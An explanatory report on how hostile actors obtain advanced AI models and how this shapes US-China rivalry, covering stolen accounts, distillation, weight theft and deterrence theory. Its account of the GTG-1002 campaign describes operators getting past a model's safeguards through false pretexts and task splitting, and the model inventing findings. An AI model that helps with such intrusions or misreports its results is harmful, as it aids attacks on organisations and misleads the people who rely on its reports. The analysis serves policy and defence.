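# Hostile actors' access to advanced AI, and how it shapes rivalry and cooperation between major powers

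## The actors, the fear and the basic concepts

In May 2026, during a US-Chinese summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the two countries would discuss how to keep AI models out of the hands of non-state actors, Semafor reported. According to AsiaOne, the plan was a joint protocol. In the same interview, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. His government was proposing to work with its main rival against terrorists and criminals while staying ahead of that rival in AI. Whether a state can do both depends on who the attackers are, what AI enables them to do, and how each power interprets the other's precautions.

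An AI system that finds software flaws for a bank's engineers can find the same flaws for a thief. AsiaOne reported that Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, exposed weaknesses so serious that banks hurried to repair their networks, and that officials warned criminal or terrorist organisations could use the model to disrupt markets. *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay by Chan for the Brookings Institution in Washington, lists other uses: faked video of political leaders, personalised fraud, help with biological or chemical weapons, and small drones that find their own targets. Much of the response falls to the United States and China, because their laboratories develop the vast majority of the top models.

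### Five kinds of attacker, and what can deter them

Chan writes about individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations. These are non-state actors, meaning they do not act for a government. The term "hostile actor" also covers groups that a government sponsors and hostile governments themselves. The distinctions matter because states have long relied on the threat of retaliation to prevent attacks, and that threat deters some actors more than others.

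Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, define deterrence as a threat or action that raises what an adversary expects to lose from some behaviour, combined with an offer of something better if the adversary holds back. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm something the adversary values. Deterrence by denial makes the target so hard to hit that an attempt looks pointless. Punishment works only if the state can reach something the adversary values more than the attack's likely gains, and if the adversary believes both the threat and the promise that it will be left alone if it complies.

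Hostile governments fit these conditions best, because they have territory, armed forces and economies that they cannot hide. A government can get around the threat by striking so that the victim does not know whom to blame, which is easier with computer code than with missiles.

A state can also work through a group, giving it money, weapons or shelter in the hope that retaliation will fall on the group alone. Lieber and Press (2013), in the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argued that this would not work for nuclear weapons. Investigators traced 73 percent of past high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators, and 97 percent of moderate- and high-fatality attacks on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Once the group is known, its sponsor is fairly easy to identify, since most groups have only one or two. The argument applies only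 in part to AI. Of the few countries that sponsor terrorism, Lieber and Press counted only Pakistan as having nuclear weapons or enough material to make one, whereas companies sell access to frontier models to the general public, so having access to one hardly narrows the list of suspects. The percentages also come from attacks that killed many people, which draw the largest investigations, rather than from intrusions into computer networks.

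Criminal networks want money, and people who want money generally value their lives, freedom and property too, so the threat of prison or confiscation can deter them. Denial can also deter them, since a theft that costs more than it brings in is not worth attempting. Punishment is difficult in practice because police must find the culprits, who may live in a country that will not hand them over.

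Terrorist groups are hard to deter with threats of punishment. Someone willing to die for a cause has little to fear from punishment, and a group without a fixed location offers no obvious target, which Trager and Zagorcheva call the "return address problem". They respond by considering the whole organisation instead of just the bomber. A large attack needs leaders, financiers, suppliers and recruits, often for years; planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 began as early as 1996. At every stage, participants weigh the risk of detection and punishment against the value of success multiplied by its probability. That probability is low early on, so a milder threat can be enough to deter them. Financiers are also often less devoted than bombers. States can also deter a group by threatening its political aims. The US and Philippine governments accommodated some goals of the Moro Islamic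 Liberation Front, an armed group in the southern Philippines, on condition that it did not cooperate with al-Qaida.

When a group wants the exact opposite of what the state wants, no such bargain is possible, and only denial remains. Morgan, in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, thinks deeply motivated terrorists will always be very hard to deter. He has more hope for legal duties on states, which can strengthen deterrence against the people who help terrorists.

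A lone attacker may have no financier, no sponsor and no political programme that a state could bargain over. That leaves the state with denial and ordinary police work. AI may matter most in such cases. If a model supplies knowledge that once required a chemist or a programmer, the attacker needs fewer accomplices, and the state has fewer people it might frighten off, turn or overhear.

In practice the categories overlap. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the Brookings collection, points out that models, cloud services and open-source tools move between state and private use.

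### Models, weights and two forms of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Last year's frontier model may no longer be one, but an attacker can still use it to do whatever they could last year, unless defences have improved.

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. A computer combines them with an input, such as a typed question, through a series of mathematical operations to produce an answer. Developers find useful weights through training, in which a computer processes enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce its errors. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Answering one user's questions with the finished model takes far fewer. The weights therefore contain the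 result of all this expensive training, in files that anyone with access can copy.

Most people use a model as a service, without access to its weights. They send a question to the company's computers, which run the model and return the answer. The company can refuse dangerous requests, keep records, close the accounts of suspicious users and replace the model overnight. These safeguards can fail, and the service is cheap. Chan put the price of access to models that reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad at several hundred dollars.

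Whoever holds a copy of the weights escapes this supervision. The holder can run the model in private and train it further until it stops refusing. Some holders have downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published and cannot recall. Others may have stolen a closed model, and the developer may not notice because theft leaves the original in place. The remaining limit is hardware, because the largest models need expensive machines, which a government owns but a lone attacker has to rent. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research nonprofit, nonetheless expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase large-scale risks from malicious actors, for instance through help with biological weapons.

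Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, attributes much of the success in keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists to strict controls on critical materials. An AI model is a file, with no equivalent of enriched uranium to control, though the chips that run it come closer to one.

### The security dilemma

Rivals can share the goal of keeping AI models away from terrorists, but their fear of each other complicates it. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). With no authority above states to enforce agreements, many of the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut any country off from its colonies, whatever the British intended. Likewise,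 a government that builds AI to find holes in its own networks before criminals do can also use it against a rival's networks.

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four possible futures, and their ratings show a tension between preventing misuse and avoiding war. If the US government ran a national project to take sole control of advanced AI, they expect the risk of misuse to be low and the risk of war to be high. Under light regulation, much as today, they rate misuse high and war medium. Only their preferred option, an internationally coordinated halt, rates low on both. These ratings are the judgements of people who advocate that halt. But it is plausible that a national project would reduce misuse while raising the risk of war, because the security that keeps terrorists out would also hide the work from Beijing.

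### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two simple games help show when such fears lead to a race. In each, two states choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other will do. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's ranking first.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

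A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and end with 2, although mutual restraint would have given each 3. The game dates from early 1950, when two researchers, Flood and Dresher, had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The story about two prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists.

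*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this structure to the AI race. Each country's security is U = m₁ − ψm₂, where m₁ is the capability of its own AI, m₂ is the capability of its rival's AI, and ψ is a positive number for how much the rival's capability reduces its security. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that pauses alone falls behind, and both countries cut safety towards the minimum. Much of this conclusion follows from the formula having no term for an accident, or for a terrorist armed with either side's model, which could hurt both countries. The paper treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and the failure to control AI as a future one.

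The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

Stag hunt:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both sides prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If A expects B to restrain, A does better by restraining too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (2 rather than 1). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, outcomes from which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is the only equilibrium.

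How much A must trust B before choosing restraint depends on the payoffs. If the figures measure value and not just rank, and p is A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain, then restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. If holding back alone would be ruinous, worth −7 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 90 percent sure that B will restrain. Jervis held that this fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else: a hunter who will starve without a meal today is likely to take the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. Cooperation becomes likelier when being cheated does less harm, cheating brings less gain, mutual restraint brings more benefit or mutual racing more harm, and each side expects restraint from the other.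 Repetition also helps, because defection is no longer the only rational choice when the same players face a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely.

Expectations of a race can also undermine cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China's public behavior does not obviously suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. But China may feel compelled to race if the American claim that a race is under way takes hold.

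Researchers disagree about which game best describes the powers' situation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, is the better model because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous for the racers themselves. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The choice between the two games depends on whether a state values racing against a rival who holds back more than restraint on both sides. A state that expects to win safely will prefer to race, but one that expects its lead to end in an accident, or in a weapon for terrorists, has reason to prefer mutual restraint.

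### Regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the result the best available choice would have produced in the circumstances that arose. It is a quantity rather than a feeling, and it does not imply blame, because a government can decide sensibly on what it knows and still end up with a large regret.

In one *GT-HarmBench* scenario, a defence minister's laboratories already fly drones that can kill without human confirmation. If the minister rejects a treaty and deploys them, the capability may reach others, for example when an armed group captures a drone and copies its software. Other countries may also imitate the use, as when a neighbour that had held back builds its own drones because the practice now looks normal. Even without an enemy, the drones may act in ways their user did not intend and hit the wrong target. Any of these outcomes could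 leave the minister's country worse off than a verifiable limit on both sides would have.

### From access to state behaviour

A hostile actor can gain the use of a capable model through a company's service, a download or a theft, or it can take over an AI system that a state built for its own use. How much more harm the actor can then do depends on what the model adds to its other means, which specialists call uplift. An attack, or the expectation of one, puts pressure on governments, which may not know who was responsible and may suspect a rival. They can build stronger AI to defend themselves, at the risk of alarming that rival, or they can agree with it to limit the AI that reaches third parties. Their choice affects how many powerful models exist and how well their owners guard them, and therefore what the next attacker can obtain.

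## How hostile actors obtain advanced AI

An attacker can gain access to a frontier model by opening an account, as any other user would. Other routes take more skill or money, but some give the attacker a copy of the model that nobody can take back.

### False and stolen accounts

Companies sell their models by monthly subscription or by the amount of text processed, and a customer who gives a false name gets the same model as everyone else. Buyers in countries where a company does not sell its models also use false names to get them.

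An attacker can also use somebody else's account. Businesses connect their software to a model with a key, a string of characters that the AI company uses to bill them. Criminals find keys in code that developers published by mistake, or break into the cloud accounts that businesses use to rent computers and AI services. Google's security researchers call this LLMjacking, after "large language model". In 2026 they dealt with cases in finance, retail, technology and transport, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). They noticed that some groups broke into companies while others pooled the stolen access and sold subscriptions to it.

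One of these resellers, Jet Night, offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. A supplier to Jet Night ran more than 500,000 requests through a victim's account in under eight hours, running up a bill of nearly $1 million for the victim. Google's researchers believe that such a business can be profitable only if it uses stolen keys.

Sellers offer stolen access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. But SecurityBrief US, citing Google's data, reported that the average underground price of AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Demand has probably grown faster than supply.

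On this route the developer's safeguards and record-keeping still apply, though the records of a stolen account point to the victim. Access ends when the company closes the account or the victim cancels the key, which probably explains several outages that Jet Night announced to its customers. But LB.ua also describes sellers who promise a free replacement for any blocked account, so a blocked user can quickly return.

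### Open-weight models and their lag

Downloading an open-weight model is free and usually legal. Small models run on a good personal computer, so only users of larger ones have to rent chips.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it without the developer's supervision and train away its refusals. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that legal demands to take a model down are more likely to work against very large or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres. Such demands do not reach copies on private disks.

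An attacker who uses an open-weight model gives up some capability, because the best models are usually closed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag behind the frontier at about three months in the period to October 2025 and about four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

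The lag in practical use may be longer than these test figures, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. An average can also hide a wide gap in a particular skill. A model that has nearly caught up in programming may still be far behind in laboratory biology, which cyber tests do not measure. Test networks without alert defenders are also easier to attack than a bank's network.

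A worked example shows what a few months mean. Researchers often measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every four months. If the best closed model can manage a 16-hour task, an open-weight model four months behind can manage an 8-hour task, so the lag equals one doubling. Four months later the figures are 32 hours and 16. In general,

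closed model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If open models lag closed ones by three months, closed models can manage tasks about 1.7 times as long. With a seven-month lag, the ratio is about 3.4. The gap in hours keeps growing even though the wait for any particular ability stays the same. If an attack requires a model that can manage 16-hour tasks, defenders have four months after a closed model reaches that level before anyone can download an equivalent. Much of the argument over restricting open release is about how much those months help defenders.

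### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and adjusts its own model until it answers similarly. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts, and train on the grades. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

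An actor that distills a model gets its own weights and part of the original's ability without ever accessing the original weights. *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google for this reason classes distillation as theft of intellectual property through legitimate access routes, separate from network intrusion. The method requires engineers, chips and a reasonably good model to start from, which companies and governments have but a terrorist cell does not.

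American accusations against Chinese developers grew in number and detail during 2026. Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, was trying to replicate the performance of American models through distillation. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of sending its Claude models more than 16 million questions through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 questions per account, so an individual account could pass for that of a busy customer.

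Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. It based the attributions on network addresses, on data attached to the requests, and in some cases on what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Since Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

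On 23 April, the White House also accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of copying American AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that they were running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He did not name any specific Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*.

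In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, which is a weaker charge than directing it. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the distilled data would have cost.

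Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download. Both points are reasons to read the lists as a rough summary of intelligence, though they do not clear the companies.

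Chinese officials rejected the accusations. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called them "pure slander", according to The American Conservative's *U.S. Accuses China of 'Industrial-Scale' AI theft*. The embassy told CNN that it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the US", that China valued intellectual property highly, and that its progress came from its own effort and international cooperation. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

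Each side has an interest in its own version being believed. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports controls on chip exports to China, which look more effective if Chinese progress depends on American models. Even so, the account data make it plausible that the questioning took place, and the reported Chinese replies do not address those data. It is far less certain how much the questioning contributed to the accused companies' models, since sixteen million answers could be the foundation of a model or a modest addition to one. The clearest test would be to train the same model without those answers, which only the accused companies can do.

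How much distillation helps hostile actors depends on what the distiller does next. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The campaigns it described targeted programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, and a model trained on such answers can acquire these skills without learning when to refuse. The distilled model's developer may or may not add refusals. The American company cannot recall the answers, even after closing the accounts that collected them. If the developer publishes the distilled model's weights, terrorists and criminals gain part of the closed model's ability without having to distill it themselves.

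### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets all of its capabilities at once. The standard analysis is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation. At the time, training OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 for a million words of output. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. As with an open-weight model, the thief may be able to remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

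RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. A Meta model leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024. The size of frontier models offers some protection, because their weights fill terabytes and a transfer that large is easier to notice than the theft of a password.

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and set a security level (SL) to match each:

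| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

At security level 3 (SL3), for example, employees should work with the model through interfaces that let them use the weights without copying them. The classes of attacker are points along a continuum, and RAND estimated what each class could do by roughly averaging expert opinions, which sometimes differed sharply. A security level therefore reflects an informed judgement that a defence would probably hold.

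AI companies do not publish where they stand on this scale, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, places the leading companies at roughly SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* quotes Anthropic describing itself as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", which does not rule out theft by the strongest attackers. If these descriptions are right, an ordinary criminal gang would probably fail to steal a leading company's weights, but a major intelligence service that made the theft a priority could well succeed.

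Defences against top state operations are still being planned. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims to achieve this level of security, SL5, by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. Competition makes the expense of SL5 harder to justify. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* recommends the lower level SL3 for current models, because criminals who stole the weights might publish them. It accepts that real assurance would require SL5, but advises even a safety-minded company against adopting it alone, partly because less careful rivals would pressure the company to hurry.

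A spy can also steal the methods used to produce a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways of obtaining such research ideas. An idea may pass to a rival in a short conversation or through a glimpse of a screen, with no large data transfer to detect. But the recipient still has to pay to train a model, so stolen ideas help a government or a large company much more than they help a terrorist group.

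### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model in 2026 involved a contractor but no theft of the model's weights. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could enable dangerous cyberattacks, and on 7 April it announced that only selected organisations would get access to it. A small group in a private chat on the messaging platform Discord gained access the same day, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

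The group gained access to Claude Mythos without breaking into Anthropic itself. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had credentials there. The group guessed the model's online address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew from an earlier data theft at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with human feedback. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor theft to a compromised open-source tool called LiteLLM.

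Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access very probably happened. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report, and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems. The group used the model, but there are no reports that it copied the weights. The group built simple websites and stayed away from cyber tasks to avoid attention, so monitoring for dangerous requests would have found little. It could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

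Anthropic could in principle have cut the group off at any time, but about two weeks after the announcement the group reportedly still had access. David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, said the leak was unsurprising because some 40 companies had received the model and thousands of their employees could probably use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). He also claimed that China must already have obtained it, but his only evidence was how easily a chat group had done so. His point about the number of people with access is stronger. Giving a model to defenders first helps them repair their systems, but every organisation that receives it adds people whose credentials an outsider can borrow or steal.

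### Transfer by a sponsoring state

A government that has built, stolen or downloaded a capable model can pass it to a group it supports. The case for this route rests more on reasoning than on known examples. The group pays little money but comes to depend on its sponsor, and the model it receives has only the safeguards that the sponsor chooses to keep.

A sponsor that runs the model on its own computers can monitor what the group does with it and cut off access. It loses that control if it hands over the weights, which the group could then sell or use against the sponsor. If only one government was known to have a closed model, the group's use of it could also reveal who supplied it.

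An open-weight model would be safer for a sponsor to give, since anyone could have been the source, but the group could also download it without the sponsor's help. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a sponsor may contribute more by providing chips, money and specialists than by providing a model. Such help would also be harder to trace than the nuclear weapons Lieber and Press discussed.

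### Rented, hijacked and smuggled computing power

Cloud companies rent chips by the hour, so a small group with some technical skill and a modest budget can run even large open-weight models. The cloud company can cancel the contract if it notices misuse, but it may see little of what a customer does on a rented machine.

Some attackers steal the computing power. In a case Google's investigators described in September 2026, an intruder entered a company's cloud account with a credential a developer had exposed by mistake. The intruder switched on AI services, requested a larger allowance of Nvidia processors and ran an AI system on the company's data at its expense, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約*. LB.ua reports that criminal and state-linked groups, including one Chinese cyber-espionage group, have also installed their own models on hacked company servers. Such groups can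 use the machines only until the victim notices, and a surge in the bill can expose them within hours.

Smuggled chips mostly serve buyers who are shut out by export controls and want to train models as well as run them. This route suits companies and governments better than terrorist cells, which can rent computing power instead. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. Once smuggled chips are installed in another country, the exporting government is unlikely to recover them.

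### The routes compared

| Route | What the actor gets | Cost | Who can manage it | Do the developer's safeguards survive? | Can anyone withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or stolen account | Use of a closed model | From about $60 a month underground | Almost anyone | Yes | Yes, but the user can often get another account |
| Open-weight download | The full weights of a model some months behind the frontier | Free, plus computing power | Anyone for small models; skilled users with rented chips for large ones | Only until the user trains them away | No |
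| Distillation | A new model with part of the original's ability | Large numbers of answers, plus training | AI companies and governments | Unlikely, though the new developer can add its own | The accounts, yes; the answers and the new model, no |
| Theft of weights | A full copy of a closed model | High for the intrusion, low for running the model | Chiefly leading states, if companies are at SL3; possibly an insider | Outside filters, no; trained refusals, only until the thief removes them | No |
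| Transfer by a state | Accounts, weights, chips or expert help | Little money, but dependence on the sponsor | Groups that a government supports | As the sponsor chooses | The sponsor can withdraw accounts and chips, but not weights |
| Rented, hijacked or smuggled computing power | The means to run or train a model, but no model | Hourly rent, a victim's bill or a smuggler's price | Small groups can rent or hijack; companies and governments smuggle | Depends on the model | Rented and hijacked machines, yes; smuggled chips, hardly |

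One route can also lead to another. A company might use false accounts to distil an American developer's closed model and publish the resulting model, which a criminal group might then run on hijacked servers. The developer could have closed the accounts at the start, and the servers' owner could evict the criminals, but nobody could withdraw the model once it was published. The company need not have intended any attack.

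## What access adds to an attacker's capacity

A stolen account or a downloaded model harms nobody until someone uses it in an attack. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, split the harm to expect from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try to carry out a catastrophic attack. The success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the damage a successful attack does. Expected harm is an average over all possible outcomes, so it can be high even if most years pass without an attack.

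Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in them can produce a large increase in expected harm. If AI doubled the number of attempts, raised the success rate by half and left severity unchanged, expected harm would triple (2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3). The factors can also move in opposite directions. AI might draw in people who would never have tried without it, and if they are less skilled than earlier attackers, the average success rate would fall while attempts rose.

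Uplift is the part of any increase in an attacker's capacity that comes from AI itself. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without AI, so researchers rely on controlled trials, tests of models, and cases where investigators can see what the attacker asked the model to do.

### Which factors AI is likely to raise

Kempkey and colleagues consider what would happen if wars other than those between great powers became more common while AI advanced. They rate the chance that each factor would increase through three pathways. Each cell below lists the near-term rating first, then the rating for more advanced AI.

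| Pathway | Attempt rate | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters pass on skills from war zones | Unlikely / unlikely | Likely / highly likely | Unlikely / realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Realistic possibility / likely | Realistic possibility / likely | Unlikely / realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Unlikely / realistic possibility | Unlikely / realistic possibility | Unlikely / realistic possibility | Low |

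The wording follows a scale British intelligence analysts use. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50, "likely" 55 to 75 and "highly likely" 80 to 90. The ratings cover the direction of change but not its size, so a factor rated highly likely to rise may rise only slightly. They assume that non-state actors obtain sufficiently capable AI, and they combine the effects of war and AI. The skills fighters have passed on so far are human ones, so the second row is the best guide to what AI itself adds.

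The argument for that row is that an AI model can give a plotter some of the help that a manual cannot, such as answering follow-up questions and explaining what went wrong, without involving a human mentor who might give the plotter away. This could increase the number of people able to plan an attack and improve the plans of those who were going to try anyway.

Severity rises less, because a plan is only part of an attack. The attacker still has to acquire materials, build something that works and put it in place undetected. Bomb-making manuals have circulated freely for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks, which Kempkey and colleagues take as evidence that these practical obstacles matter more than knowledge.

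AI agents may weaken some of these obstacles. An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it carry out a series of steps instead of only answering questions. Agents have designed chemical syntheses and run laboratory equipment under controlled conditions, and they can break into computers with little human help. They cannot yet get past screening of chemical purchases or carry a device into a guarded building. If practical obstacles are what limit attackers, AI should help them most with attacks carried out entirely through software.

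### Very many people, a few of them willing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general reason to worry about small increases in capability in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He argued that in any very large population, some people will want mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Civilisation has survived them partly because the means of mass destruction are hard to obtain. If nuclear weapons had been easy to make from common materials, these few people could have destroyed the world's cities, even though nearly everyone else is decent.

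A short calculation shows how much depends on the few. If N people each have a probability p of succeeding in a given year, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 1,000 willing actors each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 63 percent. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is about 10 percent, rising to about 63 percent over a decade if nothing changes.

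When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, the average number of successes a year. A tool that gives ten times as many people the same small chance of success is therefore as dangerous as one that makes each existing attacker ten times as likely to succeed. So the attempt rate deserves as much attention as the success rate, even if most of the additional attackers are incompetent.

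Attackers' chances of success are unlikely to be fully independent of one another. Those who rely on the same model may all receive the same wrong answer, or all learn the same working method. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 succeed or fail together, the chance of any success in a year falls from 63 percent to 0.1 percent, but a success would mean 1,000 attacks at once. Assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe and understate the chance of many together. A first attack could also inspire imitators, or lead governments to close the gap that made it possible.

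The figure of 1,000 is an illustration, not an estimate. Many terrorists do not want mass destruction. Kempkey and colleagues point out that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, money and legitimacy, and risk losing all three if they kill indiscriminately. A lone attacker has no such following to lose, so Bostrom's argument applies best to the people who would benefit most from AI help with planning.

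### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best evidence of what AI adds to an attacker's capacity comes from computer network intrusions, because an AI company can read what the attackers asked its model to do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

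The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary open-source tools for testing network security. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Once a person had chosen a target, the campaign ran roughly as follows:

1. Claude mapped the target's network and listed the services running on it.
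2. It looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it and tested whether the code worked.
3. A human operator read the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network and tried them on further systems, with human approval for the most sensitive ones.
5. It searched databases, sorted what it found by intelligence value and wrote a summary.
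6. An operator decided which data to take.

In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If human labour were the only limit, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many intrusions as before. The actual gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting credentials that did not work, and the operators had to check its claims.

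The campaign is evidence that AI lets an attacker attempt more intrusions. It is weaker evidence that each attempt is more likely to succeed, because the group breached only a handful of some 30 targets, and nobody knows how many it would have breached with human hackers alone. The account also comes from a single company, which sees only the use of its own model. But Anthropic had little to gain by reporting how easily the group had bypassed its safeguards through prompting, and the number and speed of the requests, at times several a second, are hard to explain without heavy automation.

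### What newer models do in tests

GTG-1002's operators still chose when to move from one stage of an attack to the next. The UK AI Security Institute had later models attack a simulated company network without human guidance. In its 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten.

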